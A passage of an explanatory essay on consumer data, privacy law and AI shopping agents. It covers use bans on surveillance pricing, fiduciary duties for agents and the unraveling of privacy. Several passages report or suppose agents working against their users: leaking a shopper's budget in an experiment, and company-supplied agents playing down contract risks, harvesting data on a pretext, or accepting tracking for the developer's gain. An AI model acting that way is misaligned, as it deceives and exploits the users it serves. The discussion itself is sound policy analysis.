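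The bans are better suited to leakage. A store might break one of these laws if it raised its price after guessing a shopper's budget from how the agent shopped, as a model did in the headphone experiment. That depends on whether an agent's questions count as its user's personal data. But the laws mostly concern shopping, and do little for people whose driving, rental or medical records affect what they pay.

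Use bans may also face constitutional challenges. Devlin expects the New York rent decision to matter most for laws that restrict pricing recommendations, including the state bill awaiting the governor's signature. Under the decision's reasoning, a court would ask whether the restriction reasonably fits the law's purpose. A use ban doesn't restrict what customers say about themselves, but it may still restrict the recommendations a seller gets from pricing software.

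### Agents that refuse bad terms

Better rules on consent would still require people to read what they accept. The legal scholars Robin Kar and Xiaowei Yu want courts to stop treating unread privacy policies as contracts. In their reply, Pasquale and Carter expect that companies would then put their demands into short, clear terms, which many people still wouldn't read. Consumers might then delegate the choice to agents that reject objectionable terms.

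Companies that want data would have reason to supply lenient agents themselves. Pasquale and Carter warn that such an agent could play down the risks of a contract, or collect data on the pretext of needing it to explain the terms. They call this the "NetChoice" approach, after a trade association that has challenged technology regulations in court.

American law already allows electronic agents to make binding contracts, even if no person has reviewed the terms. Pasquale and Carter point out that an agent's mistake might therefore bind its user, and that it is unclear whether the user could recover the loss from the developer. They also want laws requiring companies to let customers delegate account access, because a large company can shut down a small developer's agent with a threatening letter.

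Even an honest agent may accept a bargain that looks good only from one user's point of view, like the earlier bank customers who allow tracking for a small discount. Pasquale and Carter suggest the law could require companies to pay consumers at least 66% of the data's expected value in advance, or the same share in royalties. The figure comes from a proposal by Eric Posner and Glen Weyl, who based it on a two-thirds share of income for labor. If tracking data earned a bank $30 per customer, each customer would get about $20 instead of, say, $5.

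Pasquale and Carter offer the percentage as a starting point, and expect companies to hire experts to argue that little of their revenue comes from data. The proposal makes disclosure fairer for those who accept it, but it also adds to the pressure to disclose by raising the cost of refusing from $5 to $20. It does little for records that only sort people. The five applicants' certificates, for example, add nothing to their total pay of 15, so there is no collective gain to share.

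### A duty of loyalty

Another way to deal with lenient agents is to make their providers responsible to users. Pasquale and Carter suggest that governments could license agents after checking them for bias, or treat them as fiduciaries, which must put their users' interests first. The European Law Institute has proposed that providers disclose conflicts of interest before a consumer accepts an agent, but Pasquale and Carter doubt that people would read or understand the notice. Public agencies or nonprofit groups such as Consumer Reports could also offer their own agents.

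A duty of loyalty would help with some of the earlier problems. A loyal agent would not reveal its user's price limit, recommend more expensive flights because the user is rich, or accept tracking because its developer sells advertising. It would also have to consider how much the user dislikes disclosure, even if the user had asked only for the cheapest policy.

But loyalty to each user separately would not prevent unraveling, and could speed it up. A loyal agent for a safe driver who doesn't mind sharing data would send the driving record, since that lowers the premium. Every such disclosure raises the premiums that the provider's other users pay if they stay silent. The provider then has a conflict of interest between its customers, like a lawyer who represents both applicant 5 and applicant 1. Withholding the safe driver's record to protect the others would be disloyal to the safe driver.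 Only a rule that applied to all drivers, such as a use ban, could remove the conflict.

### Who would oppose a use ban

Peppet expected such rules to divide consumers, because a ban on using good records takes money from the people who have them. Peppet expected this group to include many educated and affluent people, and companies that want the information would side with them. In debates about data brokers, by contrast, privacy advocates could frame the issue as companies against the public.

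The recent pricing laws fit this prediction fairly well. New York City's council passed its bill by 44 votes to 5 over objections from companies such as Uber (Tissera 2026, *Julie Menin’s surveillance pricing ban passes the council*). The bill lets the council side with shoppers against companies, and its exemptions leave members of loyalty programs with little to lose. Broader proposals have had more trouble. California's governor vetoed a bill against selling sensitive data such as location and biometric information, calling the "categorical ban" a step too far, according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*.

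Peppet was somewhat optimistic because legislatures can act quickly when a threat is easy to picture. California, New York and Connecticut restricted the tracking of rental cars soon after customers first complained. Several states barred employers from requiring workers to have chips implanted under their skin before employers had much chance to try it. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) became law before most people could get a genetic test, although Congress had debated it for more than ten years.

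Unraveling usually advances in smaller steps, each of which can look beneficial. A discount for safe drivers saves them money and may prevent accidents, so a legislator who opposes it has to explain a harm that appears only after many people have accepted the discount. The people harmed are also poor advocates for their own cause. Voters may sympathize with someone who has inherited an illness, but Peppet thought they would find it easy to ignore people who wanted to hide a criminal record or a poor education.
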